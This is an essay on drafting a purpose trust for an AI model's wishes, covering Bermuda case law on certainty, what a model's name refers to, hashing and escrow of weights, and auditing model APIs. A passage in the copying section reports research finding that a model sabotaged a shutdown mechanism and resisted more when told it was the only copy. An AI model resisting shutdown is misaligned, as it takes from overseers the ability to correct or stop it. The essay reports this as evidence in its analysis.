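He rejected the idea that a trust is always valid if the trustee can carry out at least one of its purposes, and said that a court must consider how the vague parts affect the whole. He gave no example of a trust with several purposes in which the vague ones would invalidate the trust, which leaves a gap in the test.

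Kawaley also held that judges should read a purpose trust deed in favour of validity where they can. He inferred this from the 1998 reform's aim of making purpose trusts easy to create and attractive to business. Under the Act, a trust that fails the certainty condition is invalid. Talbot Rice took this harsh result as a sign that the condition was strict, but Kawaley thought the legislature must have meant such a harsh result to be exceptional. A similar disagreement arose over the Bermudian reformers' decision not to copy the Cayman statute's power to rescue uncertain trusts. Kawaley thought this decision suited a flexible test, under which few trusts would need rescuing, but it could equally mean that the reformers wanted vague trusts to fail.

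The judgment is more convincing when it separates the *scope* of a purpose from the choice of *means*. Trustees might disagree about whether a new factory or a new chief executive would do more to keep Formosa Plastics competitive. Both are clearly attempts to keep it competitive, so the disagreement is about business judgement and doesn't make the purpose uncertain. Kawaley concluded that wide purposes often cause less trouble than narrow ones because fewer proposals are borderline. He thought sensible trustees would never consider the war or the abortion campaigns.

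He provisionally rejected the unworkability argument too. In his view, a purpose trust that is impracticably wide need not be invalid under the Act.

### The Founders' Vision and the Formosa group

The Founders' Vision is the closest thing in the case to a model's wishes, since it records what particular minds wanted and directs a trustee to bring it about. It begins with the brothers' philosophy, roughly that people exist to contribute to the world and that those who succeed should help others succeed. One passage says that "providing assistance" is in fact "maintaining control". The document then describes the hospital and colleges and ends with five numbered wishes, including the continued growth of the companies.

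Kawaley admitted that the Vision looked woolly at first, and accepted that a trust with the sole purpose of implementing it would probably be too uncertain. But the trustees could carry out the other purposes regardless, and the Vision gave them guidance on how to do so. A statement that is too vague to be a purpose can therefore still make other purposes clearer.

He treated the China Trust similarly. One of its purposes was to invest in enterprises "significant and meaningful in their social impact", which he found uncertain by itself but clear enough when read with the rest of the deed. The China version of the Vision was certain enough even in isolation, because it specified how the trustees should pursue it, by investing in businesses and charities that fitted China's market reforms.

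Kawaley cited Confucius, Plato and a study of a town in eastern Nigeria to show that strangers could understand the brothers' ideas, though he added that he would have reached the same conclusions without them. Most settlors cannot expect such a generous reading, and a model's stated wishes might not have such familiar precedents.

The definition of the group is more relevant to "successors". In the version Kawaley quoted, the Formosa Group Companies are those "generally viewed as part of the Formosa Plastics Group" or created by the founders or at their direction. It isn't obvious whose view counts. It could be the Taiwanese public's, the stock market's or the family's. Kawaley nevertheless described the shares as "clearly defined". He didn't discuss the words "generally viewed" or record any certainty argument against them.

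This is weak support for a deed covering models "generally regarded as versions of Orin 3". Formosa Plastics had existed for nearly half a century when the brothers' first trust began, so people had time to form a general view. Mistakes about which companies belonged to the group would also have mattered little, because trustees who were unsure about one company could buy shares in another. The Orin 3 trustee can't avoid doubtful cases so easily. If Orin 3 wants the money to go to malaria nets and a disputed successor wants computing time, she has to decide whether the successor counts as a version of Orin 3.

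### Why a later variation can't rescue the deed

Bermuda's Act lets a court approve a scheme that varies a trust's purposes. The Wang trustees asked for such a scheme in case they lost on certainty. They argued that the power to vary "a purpose trust" should cover invalid trusts too, because the Act describes non-compliant trusts as "purpose trusts" that are invalid.

Talbot Rice answered that a trust whose purposes are too vague never comes into existence as a purpose trust. The trustees would hold the property on a resulting trust for the brothers' estates, and a court would have no purposes to vary. The amendment clause could not rescue the trust either, because it is part of the deed that failed.

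Kawaley found her answer compelling. He didn't think a settlor who broke the certainty rule should get a "Get Out of Jail Free" card. This view carries somewhat less weight than his test, because he had upheld the trusts and didn't need to decide the fallback arguments. Still, a developer would be unwise to sign the one-line Orin 3 deed now and plan to ask a court to define "successors" once Orin 4 exists.

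One passage from Kawaley is hard to reconcile with this. While explaining that something impracticable today may be feasible in 50 years, he imagined a trust made in 2022 with the sole purpose of "investing in companies involved in commercial inter-planetary travel". He wrote that this trust would be invalid for uncertainty, but that the trustee could seek to amend it to cover companies "promoting or carrying out" such travel.

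If the trust is invalid, then by his own reasoning there is nothing to amend. The example also illustrates uncertainty poorly, because the purpose is fairly clear. Most people could say whether a company sells trips to Mars. In 2022 none did, so the trustee's difficulty would be that she had nothing to invest in yet.

Perhaps Kawaley thought that trustees can't "carry out" a purpose that they have no way to begin. If other judges agreed, that could matter for deals with AI models, because most of the payment in Redwood Research's proposal must wait for better ways of judging the model, and nobody knows when those will arrive. A trust with the sole purpose of paying out "once a reliable test of a model's honesty exists" looks uncomfortably like the space travel trust. It would be safer to give the trustee something useful to do from the first day.

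### Is the bar too low?

Baker McKenzie, which was on the losing side, argues in its article that little in the statute justifies such a low bar, and that a trust can't be valid unless people know whether a proposed purpose falls within it. That seems partly right. The phrase "to allow the trust to be carried out" gives Kawaley some basis for looking at the trust as a whole, but it doesn't answer Lord Eldon's worry in *Morice* about correcting a trustee who misuses the money. A vague purpose that survives alongside clear ones may also give the trustee an excuse, since almost any spending could count as implementing somebody's vision.

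When a trust's purpose is loosely worded, it matters more who checks that it is carried out. According to Baker McKenzie, the same few members of the Wang family sat on the boards of the trust companies and acted as the trusts' enforcers, with no professional trustee involved. A developer that wants its promise to a model to be credible should probably avoid that arrangement.

The ruling may change on appeal. Baker McKenzie reported in 2022 that appeals had been filed, and Appleby's *Purpose trusts* (2026) reports that Bermuda's Court of Appeal heard the case in January 2025 but had not given judgment by April 2026. It is unclear whether Kawaley's certainty test is among the points under appeal. Appleby mentions only his ruling that a trust may mix charitable and non-charitable purposes, "among others". Chambers and Partners' *Litigation 2026* lists the question whether such mixed trusts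 are "void for uncertainty", which combines two arguments that Kawaley decided separately. (The Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022) is a separate ruling, on trustees' powers.) For now the test rests on one trial judge's decision, which does not bind courts outside Bermuda.

### The Orin 3 deed in Bermuda

Suppose the developer signs the original deed, "to carry out the wishes of Orin 3 and its successors", under Bermuda law. If Orin 3 asked at launch for a donation to a malaria charity, and has repeated the request under every system prompt since, the trustee can be fairly confident that the donation is within the purpose. But if Orin 4 then asks for $200,000 of computing time, the trustee can't tell whether that payment is within the purpose, because she doesn't know whether Orin 4 is a successor.

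A Bermuda judge would try to find a meaning that saved the trust. Kawaley relied on *Whicker v Hume* (1858), in which the House of Lords upheld a charitable gift for "education and learning all over the world". "Learning" could have meant several things, but the Lords took it to mean teaching because it stood next to "education". The Orin 3 deed has only one line, so a judge would have few neighbouring words to use in interpreting "successors".

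If she couldn't settle on a meaning, she would have to ask whether the trustee could still carry out the trust. The trustee's lawyer would say yes, because the trustee can follow Orin 3's wishes and leave the successors out. An English court would probably reject this argument, but it has some chance in Bermuda. The opposing lawyer would reply that the deed has a single purpose, like a trust containing only the Founders' Vision, which Kawaley thought would probably fail. The reply seems a bit stronger to me, because "Orin 3" and "wishes" are themselves unclear, and removing the successors may not leave a purpose clear enough to carry out.

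Kawaley's flexible approach may not extend to "successors". He explained that a trust for people raises one question with a definite answer, who is in the class, while a trust for purposes leaves more room for judgement. Whether Orin 4 is a successor is the same kind of question as who is in the class, even though it arises in a purpose trust. The deed's purpose is also too narrow to benefit from the flexibility of a broad one. Almost any sensible project might improve living standards, but a project can carry out a model's wishes only if the model has asked for it.

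The developer could do better by copying the structure of the Wang deeds. The first purpose might be to pay for storing the weights released on launch day, and the next to donate to causes named in a list attached to the deed. The wishes of Orin 3 and its successors could come last, with a recital explaining which models the developer meant. If a judge found the last purpose too vague, the trustee could still carry out the others. But the money might then all go to storage and the listed causes, which would be a poor result if the last purpose was what persuaded Orin 3 to help.

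The cost of litigation is another reason not to rely on Bermuda's leniency. The Wang trusts survived an 80-day trial with billions of dollars at stake. A $1 million trust could run out of money a small fraction of the way through such a trial, and the developer, which gets the money back if the purpose fails, would have a motive to bring the case. Writing a purpose that would pass the stricter English test is worthwhile even in Bermuda, because it leaves less to dispute.

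## What does the name of an AI model refer to?

The words "Orin 3" in the deed could refer to the launch-day weights, a saved checkpoint, the product on sale, the whole brand, a single conversation or the character people talk to. Usually nobody needs to choose between these, because someone who asks Orin 3 to fix a spreadsheet is dealing with all of them at once. A trustee with $1 million to spend may have to choose, because over time some of them change or end while others continue.

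### Brands, versions and release dates

On the broadest reading, the name refers to the brand. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A deed for "Claude Fable" would then cover all three and any later model Anthropic calls Claude Fable, even one trained from scratch. It would not cover a model with the same weights but a different brand name.

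According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A deed that names "Claude Fable 5.2" therefore covers Mythos 5.2 if the name refers to the weights, but not if it refers to the product.

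The two products can also behave differently. The software blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on the Terminal-Bench test, despite identical weights. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

A version label is narrower than a brand, but it can still cover more than one model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned users that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics, in under 5% of sessions on average. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had got worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm showed within a day that the weights were the same and that Anthropic's software was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A trustee who put questions to "Fable 5" that month could have received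 answers from Opus 4.8.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, but kept the name. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, links this "particularly sycophantic" version to a wave of people who believed they had awakened a new being in their chats. A trust deed for "GPT-4o" would have covered the model before, during and after the update. If a trustee had asked the model about its wishes that week, it might have given whatever answer she seemed to want.

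Adding a release date, as in "the model that the developer released as Orin 3 on launch day", excludes later updates, but the drafter still has to say which part of the release she means. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, for example, and customers received safeguards and a fallback model as well as weights.

### Files and systems

A weights file is the most definite candidate, since a hash (a short string computed from a file) can identify it exactly. A deed that identifies the model by this file would cover every exact copy, whatever the seller calls it, including stolen copies. It would leave out a quantised copy, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save money, even though users might barely notice the difference.

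A checkpoint is a weights file too, but the drafter could easily name the wrong one. Developers usually train a base model to predict text and then train it further to act as an assistant. The deal did not involve Orin 3's base checkpoint, only the released model, though the two may share some traits. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who asked three open models to play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. One direction in that activity separated the usual helpful assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons. Pushing base models in the assistant's direction made them more agreeable, so part of the assistant's character seems to exist before assistant training.

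The deployed system is the weights together with the prompt, tools, memory and safeguards around them. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) distinguishes a conversational agent such as ChatGPT from its core model, such as GPT-4. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) likewise focuses on long-running agents that remember past interactions, because people can form relationships with them. A deed for the deployed system would cover those memories but not a copy of the weights alone, whether in storage or in another company's product.

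The system changes whenever somebody edits the prompt. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced as it sails. An agent may receive updated weights, then a modified prompt, then new memories, with no obvious point at which it stops being the original.

### Truth Terminal

One AI system already has its own fund: Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous on the social network X in 2024. Andy Ayrey, a researcher from New Zealand, made it by fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama 70B on about 500 megabytes of data from his conversations with Claude Opus. Traders launched a cryptocurrency token in response to its posts, and people sent it so many tokens that its holdings reached tens of millions of dollars. According to dev.ua's *An AI bot from New Zealand became a crypto millionaire*, which retells a BBC report,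 Ayrey's side set up a non-profit called the Truth Collective in early 2025 to hold the bot's crypto assets and intellectual property until AIs can own things themselves.

Suppose the Truth Collective held these assets on trust "to carry out the wishes of Truth Terminal". The weights alone don't produce the posts that people know. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey explains that he selects among branches of the model's output and works towards the novel ones. The bot also can't post without him. If "Truth Terminal" refers to the weights, its wishes include everything on the branches he discarded, which may contradict what he kept. If it refers to the character on X, its wishes are partly Ayrey's, and Truth Terminal might end when he loses interest, even if the weights still exist.

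Ayrey told CIP that the agent might be the model, the ideas in it or the bot, and that he was unclear about which. This uncertainty may not matter much to a foundation whose founder can decide as he goes along what Truth Terminal wants, but it would matter to a trustee who had to defend her spending in court.

### What philosophers think we talk to

Philosophers have tried to work out which of these things, if any, has the beliefs and desires that people attribute to a chatbot. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) is the most detailed attempt. He thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

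Beckmann and Butlin set out how he gets there. Chalmers rules out the model itself for three reasons:

- It is an abstract function, which could exist without anybody running it.
- It doesn't change during a conversation.
- It behaves too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to fit.

Hardware is also a poor candidate for what the name refers to, because a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, while a single chip may work on many people's conversations at once. An alternative is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. But a company can switch models halfway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before.

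Congdon quotes Chalmers's definition, in which each instance in a thread is the "successor" of the previous one. This gives "successor" another possible meaning in the Orin 3 deed. On Chalmers's usage, Orin 3's successor is whatever produces the next reply in the same chat. If the developer moved that chat to Orin 4, Orin 4 would be a successor only in that chat.

A deed for one thread would cover the conversation in which Orin 3 agreed to help, but not the millions of others. That fits the deal fairly well, because Orin 3 promised nothing in the others. The trustee would have to store the thread's state, which includes the conversation so far, as well as the weights. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that, on many leading theories, an AI survives being switched off if somebody keeps both.

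The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. He thinks little more than a transcript passes from each step to the next, and calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Congdon expects that alternating between two companies' models at every token (a word or part of a word) would still produce coherent answers, which would make coherence poor evidence that a single thing produced an answer.

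Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how the models work. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101, it draws on 64,000 channels from earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers, which is much more information than a transcript contains. A different model that took over the conversation would get the text without those signals. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

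They also treat the character as a serious candidate for what the name refers to. In a small experiment, they gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They asked it "who are you?" ten times, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". Then they slightly altered the stored traces of its earlier replies, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. So the character depends on something measurable inside the model and can change mid-conversation.

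On one of the two persona views, a mind is the machinery in a model that operates whenever a given character is active, in any conversation. A deed worded this way would cover every chat in which Orin 3 acts as its usual assistant, but not those in which a customer had persuaded it to become a villain. Most people who wrote "the wishes of Orin 3" would probably want that. But the trustee would need a way to tell which character was active, and there is only partial evidence so far that characters have definite boundaries.

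Beckmann and Butlin leave three candidates open and allow that no single answer may be correct, so a judge has no settled theory to apply. The developer doesn't need one, because it can stipulate what "Orin 3" means. But if it picks something the model doesn't care about, the promise is worth little to the model that did the work. Arbel and colleagues raise this problem with Anthropic's 2025 commitment to preserve its models' weights, which the company made partly because models sometimes act to avoid shutdown. If the thing with goals is a conversation or a swarm of agents, keeping the weights gives it no reason to accept being turned off.

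Some evidence indicates that models care about their copies. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt warned that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to copies. The evidence is fairly weak, since a prompt about never running again might also just encourage a model to act out a familiar kind of story.

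### Copying, updating and merging

The same facts bear on whether an AI could be a legal person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, count them against personhood for current systems. A court must know whom to serve and whether the party in front of it is the one that signed the contract. But a developer can run many copies of a model, which makes it unclear which copy is the person. Retraining the model may or may not leave the same person in place, and if the developer merges two models, nobody knows whose obligations survive. Alexander, Simon and Pinard expect the case for personhood to improve as the technology develops.

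Arbel and colleagues would avoid the difficulty with a new kind of company, which humans would own and AIs would run. An AI would need the company's digital certificate to act for it, so a court could trace an action to the company without deciding which AI took it. Leibo and colleagues also want AIs to have a stable address, perhaps a registration or a cryptographic key. They point to maritime law, where a court can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach.

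A purpose trust needs less than this, because nobody will sue Orin 3 or collect its debts. It therefore hardly matters that thousands of copies run at once. If every copy asks for malaria nets, the trustee can buy nets without working out which copy is the real Orin 3. She has a problem when copies disagree, or when a request comes from an updated or merged model. A digital certificate might help her check where a request came from, but it would identify the certificate's holder, which may not be the model the developer promised to help.

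### When a court can repair the name

Courts often give effect to a document that describes something wrongly, under an old rule that a false description does no harm if it is clear what the writer meant. In *Re Smalley* (1929), a man left his property to "my wife Eliza Ann Smalley". His lawful wife was Mary Ann, and his marriage to Eliza Ann was bigamous. The English Court of Appeal gave the property to Eliza Ann, because he lived with her as his wife and had used her name. The same rule would probably save a deed that gave the wrong launch date for Orin 3, if nothing else about the description was in doubt.

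Courts can also give effect to a name that fits several people if evidence shows which one was meant. In *Re Jackson* (1933), a woman left part of her estate to "my nephew Arthur Murphy", but she had three nephews of that name. The judge admitted evidence of which one she meant, and that nephew received the gift. Without such evidence, the gift fails. In *Asten v Asten* (1894), a father left his sons newly built houses in Sudeley Place, but the will left the house numbers blank. The description fitted each of his houses there equally well, so the judge held the gifts void for uncertainty.

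An exact match with a name can defeat what the writer probably intended. A Scotsman left money to "the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children", the exact name of a society based in London. He had lived in Scotland, where a society with a very similar name did the same work. In 1915 the House of Lords gave the money to the London society. Similarly, if the developer's price list contains a product called exactly "Orin 3" on the day the deed is signed, a judge might hold the developer to that product, even if its engineers meant something else.

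The Orin 3 deed is harder to repair than Smalley's will, because Smalley had one woman in mind and got one word wrong. The developer probably never chose between the release, the product and the conversation, since it had no reason to tell them apart when it signed. Its staff's emails would use the same ambiguous name, "Orin 3". A court can rectify a deed (correct its wording) on convincing proof that it fails to record what the settlor had decided, but here there may be no decision to restore. A judge who wanted to save the trust could pick the launch-day release, since most of the readings involve it, and this would be easier if nobody in court argued for a different one.

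### The Orin 3 family

A few years after launch, the developer's servers and other people's hold a whole family of models with some claim to the name:

- The base checkpoint, which the developer saved before training the model to be an assistant. It never had a public name.
- The release, which the developer made from the base checkpoint and began selling as Orin 3 on launch day. This is the model that helped find the flaws in the safety tests.
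- The quantised copy, which is the release at lower precision. The developer runs it on cheaper servers and sells it as Orin 3 too.
- The safety fine-tune, which the developer made six months later by training the release to refuse more requests. It replaced the release on the website without a change of name.
- Orin 3 Mini, a small model that the developer trained on the release's answers, a process called distillation. It has the name and much of the manner, but none of the weights.
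- The merge, which another company made under licence by combining the release's weights with those of its own model, Heron. The company sells it as Heron 2.
- Orin 4, which the developer trained from scratch. It shares the brand and nothing else.

Which of these should count as successors is a separate choice, but even the named model alone can cause the trustee problems. Suppose the release asked for the money to go to malaria nets. Two years later, the trustee puts the question to "Orin 3" on the developer's website, which is now the safety fine-tune, and it answers that it is an AI and has no wishes. If "Orin 3" in the deed means whatever the developer currently sells under that name, that answer counts. The developer trained the model to give that answer and gets the $1 million back if the trust fails.

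## How can a deed identify one exact set of weights?

A deed can identify one exact set of weights by listing a hash of every file in the release. Anyone who holds a file can then check whether it is the one the developer released on launch day, and two people who check the same file will get the same result. The trustee who asked "Orin 3" about its wishes had only a product name to identify the model, so she got an answer from the safety fine-tune.

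### How a hash works

A common hash function is SHA-256, which works roughly like this:

1. The computer reads the file as one long string of bits and pads the end so that it divides evenly into blocks of 512.
2. It starts from a fixed 256-bit number that the published standard supplies.
3. It scrambles the first block into that number over 64 rounds of shifting and adding, which gives a new 256-bit number.
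4. It scrambles the next block into the result, and carries on to the end of the file.
5. The final 256-bit number is the hash. People usually write it as 64 characters.

The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in a computer's memory. Nobody has a practical way to reconstruct a large file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash. The developer can therefore print the hash in a public deed without revealing the weights, and can't later produce a different file that matches it.

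Cryptographers have broken older hash functions, and a trust may last for decades. Listing a second hash from an unrelated function, such as BLAKE3, would take little effort and would help identify the weights if the first function were broken.

### What the schedule lists

A release usually consists of several files, so the developer would list them in a schedule, an attachment that forms part of the deed. Software engineers already keep such lists. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that gives each file's path and its hash. A schedule for Orin 3 might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

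| File | Contents | SHA-256 begins |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1-of-2.safetensors | First half of the weights | 7be1940c |
| weights-2-of-2.safetensors | Second half of the weights | e05d3a62 |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for turning text into numbers | 41f8c7d9 |
| config.json | Number and size of the model's layers | b26a0e15 |
| chat_template.txt | Markers between the user's words and the model's | 0d93f58e |

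The last three files are small, but the weights don't work properly without them. With another model's tokenizer, the same weights would probably produce gibberish. The schedule should also name the hash function and the file format (here safetensors, a common one for weights), so that somebody can repeat the check in thirty years. A developer that wants the deed to cover the deployed system could add the launch-day system prompt as another file.

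This description should easily pass the "is or is not" test, since a file's hash is either listed or not. But the developer must complete the schedule before signing, or the deed will depend on a missing list, as in *Butler*.

A hash can't show that the listed file was ever Orin 3. *Proof of retention*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a lab could register a file of zeros and keep it unchanged. The post proposes that an outside auditor certify the original file. For Orin 3, the auditor might run the listed files on launch day and compare the outputs with those of the public service.

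### Signing

Developers already hash models to sign them. *Sentry* (2025) explains the usual procedure. A program computes a short hash of the content and signs the hash with the developer's private key, which the developer keeps secret. Anyone who receives the content can then hash it again and check the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard for signing AI models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), one signature covers a list of hashes of files, which can include the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

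Some developers now sign their models, but adoption is incomplete. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The OpenSSF working group's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) records adoption by IBM and Cohere, and discussions about using signed records to represent a model's lineage. However, the accompanying software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha" when it was released in October 2025. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers do sign models, but that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual job.

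A valid signature shows who made a claim about a file, but the claim may still be false. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves users to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that these signatures cover stored files, not a model's answers.

A digital signature adds little for Orin 3 itself, because the developer signs the deed and the deed contains the hashes. It would be more useful for files the developer releases later, provided the schedule includes the developer's public key.

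### A sealed copy

Nobody can rebuild a lost file from its hash, so the deed should also require an independent custodian to hold a sealed copy. When the files arrive, the custodian would compute the hashes on its own machine, compare them with the schedule, run the model on a few prompts to check that it works, and store everything offline.

Companies already sell a similar service called escrow. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* describes deposits of models, prompts and configurations, with tests to check that someone could rebuild a working system from them. Codekeeper also updates its deposits daily, which would defeat the purpose here because the trust needs a launch-day copy that stays unchanged.

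A developer may object that a second copy gives thieves a second target. *Proof of retention* proposes instead that the developer keep the file and periodically publish a short mathematical proof that it still holds the file with the registered fingerprint. The proof reveals nothing about the file's contents. The post estimates that storage costs a few hundred dollars a year, or $10,000 over thirty years with backups, which is 1% of the Orin 3 fund.

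*Safety cases we can check together*, another 2026 post, proposes that developers publish a hash for each deployed version and put an identical copy in escrow, to be released on a schedule they commit to in advance.

Escrow seems better for this trust. A proof of retention shows the trustee that Orin 3's weights exist, but she would still need help running them from a developer that gains if the trust fails.

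### When a hash is too exact

Splitting two weights files into four produces four new hashes, although the numbers haven't changed. Converting the files to another format also changes the hashes. The developer can avoid some of this trouble by hashing each tensor (a table of weights) instead of each file. Those hashes stay the same after splitting, and also after conversion if the new format stores the numbers the same way.

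Quantising is harder to deal with because it changes the numbers. Take a single weight of 0.137. At 16 bits, the file stores it as 0011000001100010, which a computer reads as about 0.13696. A simple 4-bit scheme stores a small whole number instead, along with a scale that a block of neighbouring weights shares. If the scale is 0.02, the calculation is:

0.137 ÷ 0.02 = 6.85, which rounds to 7

7 × 0.02 = 0.14

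The file now holds 0111 in place of the sixteen digits. This weight has changed by about 2%, but such errors partly cancel across billions of weights, and users may hardly notice a difference. The file's hash, however, is completely different from the original.

Two computers can turn the same weights into different 4-bit files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, quantised one model on an Apple machine and a Linux machine with the same recipe. The files differed in three of the four formats they tried, because the machines rounded differently while choosing the scales. Two such 4-bit versions differed by 0.06% in how well they predicted text, too little to distinguish from chance. In another test, two files differed in only one tensor, where the software had used different codes for zero.

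The developer could bring its own quantised copies within the deed by listing their hashes too. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation requires measuring and signing again, and nobody can list the hash of a conversion that doesn't exist yet.

### A reference copy and a tolerance

To fix this, the deed can list hashes for one reference copy, the launch-day files, and state how far another copy may differ and still count as the same model. The drafter then has to decide what to measure when comparing copies.

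The cleanest check, which needs no tolerance, is to repeat the conversion from the reference copy and see whether the new file's hash matches. Liu and Tsai recommend this, but it requires good records of the recipe, the software version, the machine's settings and any calibration data (text that guides the rounding). They examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and none recorded enough to repeat the conversion without guessing. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories and, after supplying two missing details, matched seven exactly. The eighth came from an older software release and never matched. A developer that quantises its own model could save these details at the time with almost no extra work.

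A drafter might instead limit how far any weight can move, but someone who chooses which weights to change can alter the model's behaviour a lot within a small limit. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary variation between machines, and that their statistics did not detect a targeted edit.

The tolerance could also apply to the model's answers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give a trusted copy of the model the same prompt and random seed (the number that fixes a model's otherwise random choices) as the service under test, then compare the two outputs token by token. More than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model properly. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, so a tolerance that allowed only for hardware differences would exclude 4-bit copies.

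Karvonen and colleagues found that, for one of their models, a legitimate piece of software deviated about as much as mild quantisation did. They think users must decide for themselves whether that much deviation is acceptable. In a trust, the settlor should set the limit in the deed, because a trustee or judge would have no basis for choosing one later.

Benchmark scores are easier to explain to a court and less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. But an unrelated model could get the same score.

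Any tolerance loose enough to include 4-bit copies might also include a light fine-tune, and the Orin 3 trustee needs to exclude the safety fine-tune. The deed would be safer if it required a particular origin as well as similar behaviour. A copy would count only if somebody made it from the reference copy by changing the format, the division into files or the precision, without further training. Its answers would also have to stay within a stated limit on a stated set of prompts. Whether anyone trained the copy further is a question of fact. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but "at least 90% of tokens match" lacks the vagueness of "substantially the same" and avoids the problem of degree in *Clayton v Ramsden*.

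### Microchips and look-alikes

Drafters of pet trusts worry about a similar substitution. A carer who is paid for as long as the dog lives has a reason to replace it quietly when it dies. Kinship's *Why You Should Get a Trust For Your Pet ASAP* mentions a caregiver who used three animals in succession.

The *Pet Trust Primer* from the ASPCA, an American animal welfare charity, suggests identifying the pet with photos, a microchip or a DNA sample. HuffPost's *A Legal Introduction to a Pet Trust Fund* says DNA may be the best method, though expensive, and suggests leaving the sample with a vet or another reliable person. *Estate Planning for Pet Owners* (2008), by the law professor Gerry Beyer, also recommends that the trustee inspect the animal regularly.

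Like the custodian's sealed copy, the vet's sample gives the trustee a reference that the carer can't tamper with. But a model's hash changes as soon as somebody converts the file, whereas a dog's DNA stays the same as it ages.

If the trustee of the Orin 3 trust paid the developer to keep the model running for the public, the developer would be the model's carer and could save money by serving a cheaper model under the same name.

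### Inspecting a model over the internet

A trustee who uses Orin 3 through a website sees only its answers, so she has no file to hash. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave their family name and developer, but answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make them give a false name. Software trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than chance at telling quantised copies from originals.

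Statistical tests do better. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a trusted copy to test whether both could have come from the same model. Cai and colleagues tried this test on a service that sent only some requests to an 8-bit copy. When the copy answered a fifth of the requests, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that made no substitutions.

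*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service runs the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and has the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times. The tester then scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy, and ranks the service's answer to each prompt among the copy's 100. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so ranks that bunch together mean something has changed.

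The test was set to wrongly flag an honest service 5% of the time. It detected 4-bit copies of three small models between 39% and 64% of the time, averaged over every share of answers the copy might supply, from none to all. For 8-bit copies of two of these models, the detection rate was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

The newest of these tests accounts for honest services running the same model with different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) reason in *API-TAIL* that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stay improbable under the claimed model. Their method corrects for the general shift and counts the outliers. Across 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.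 Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics chip.

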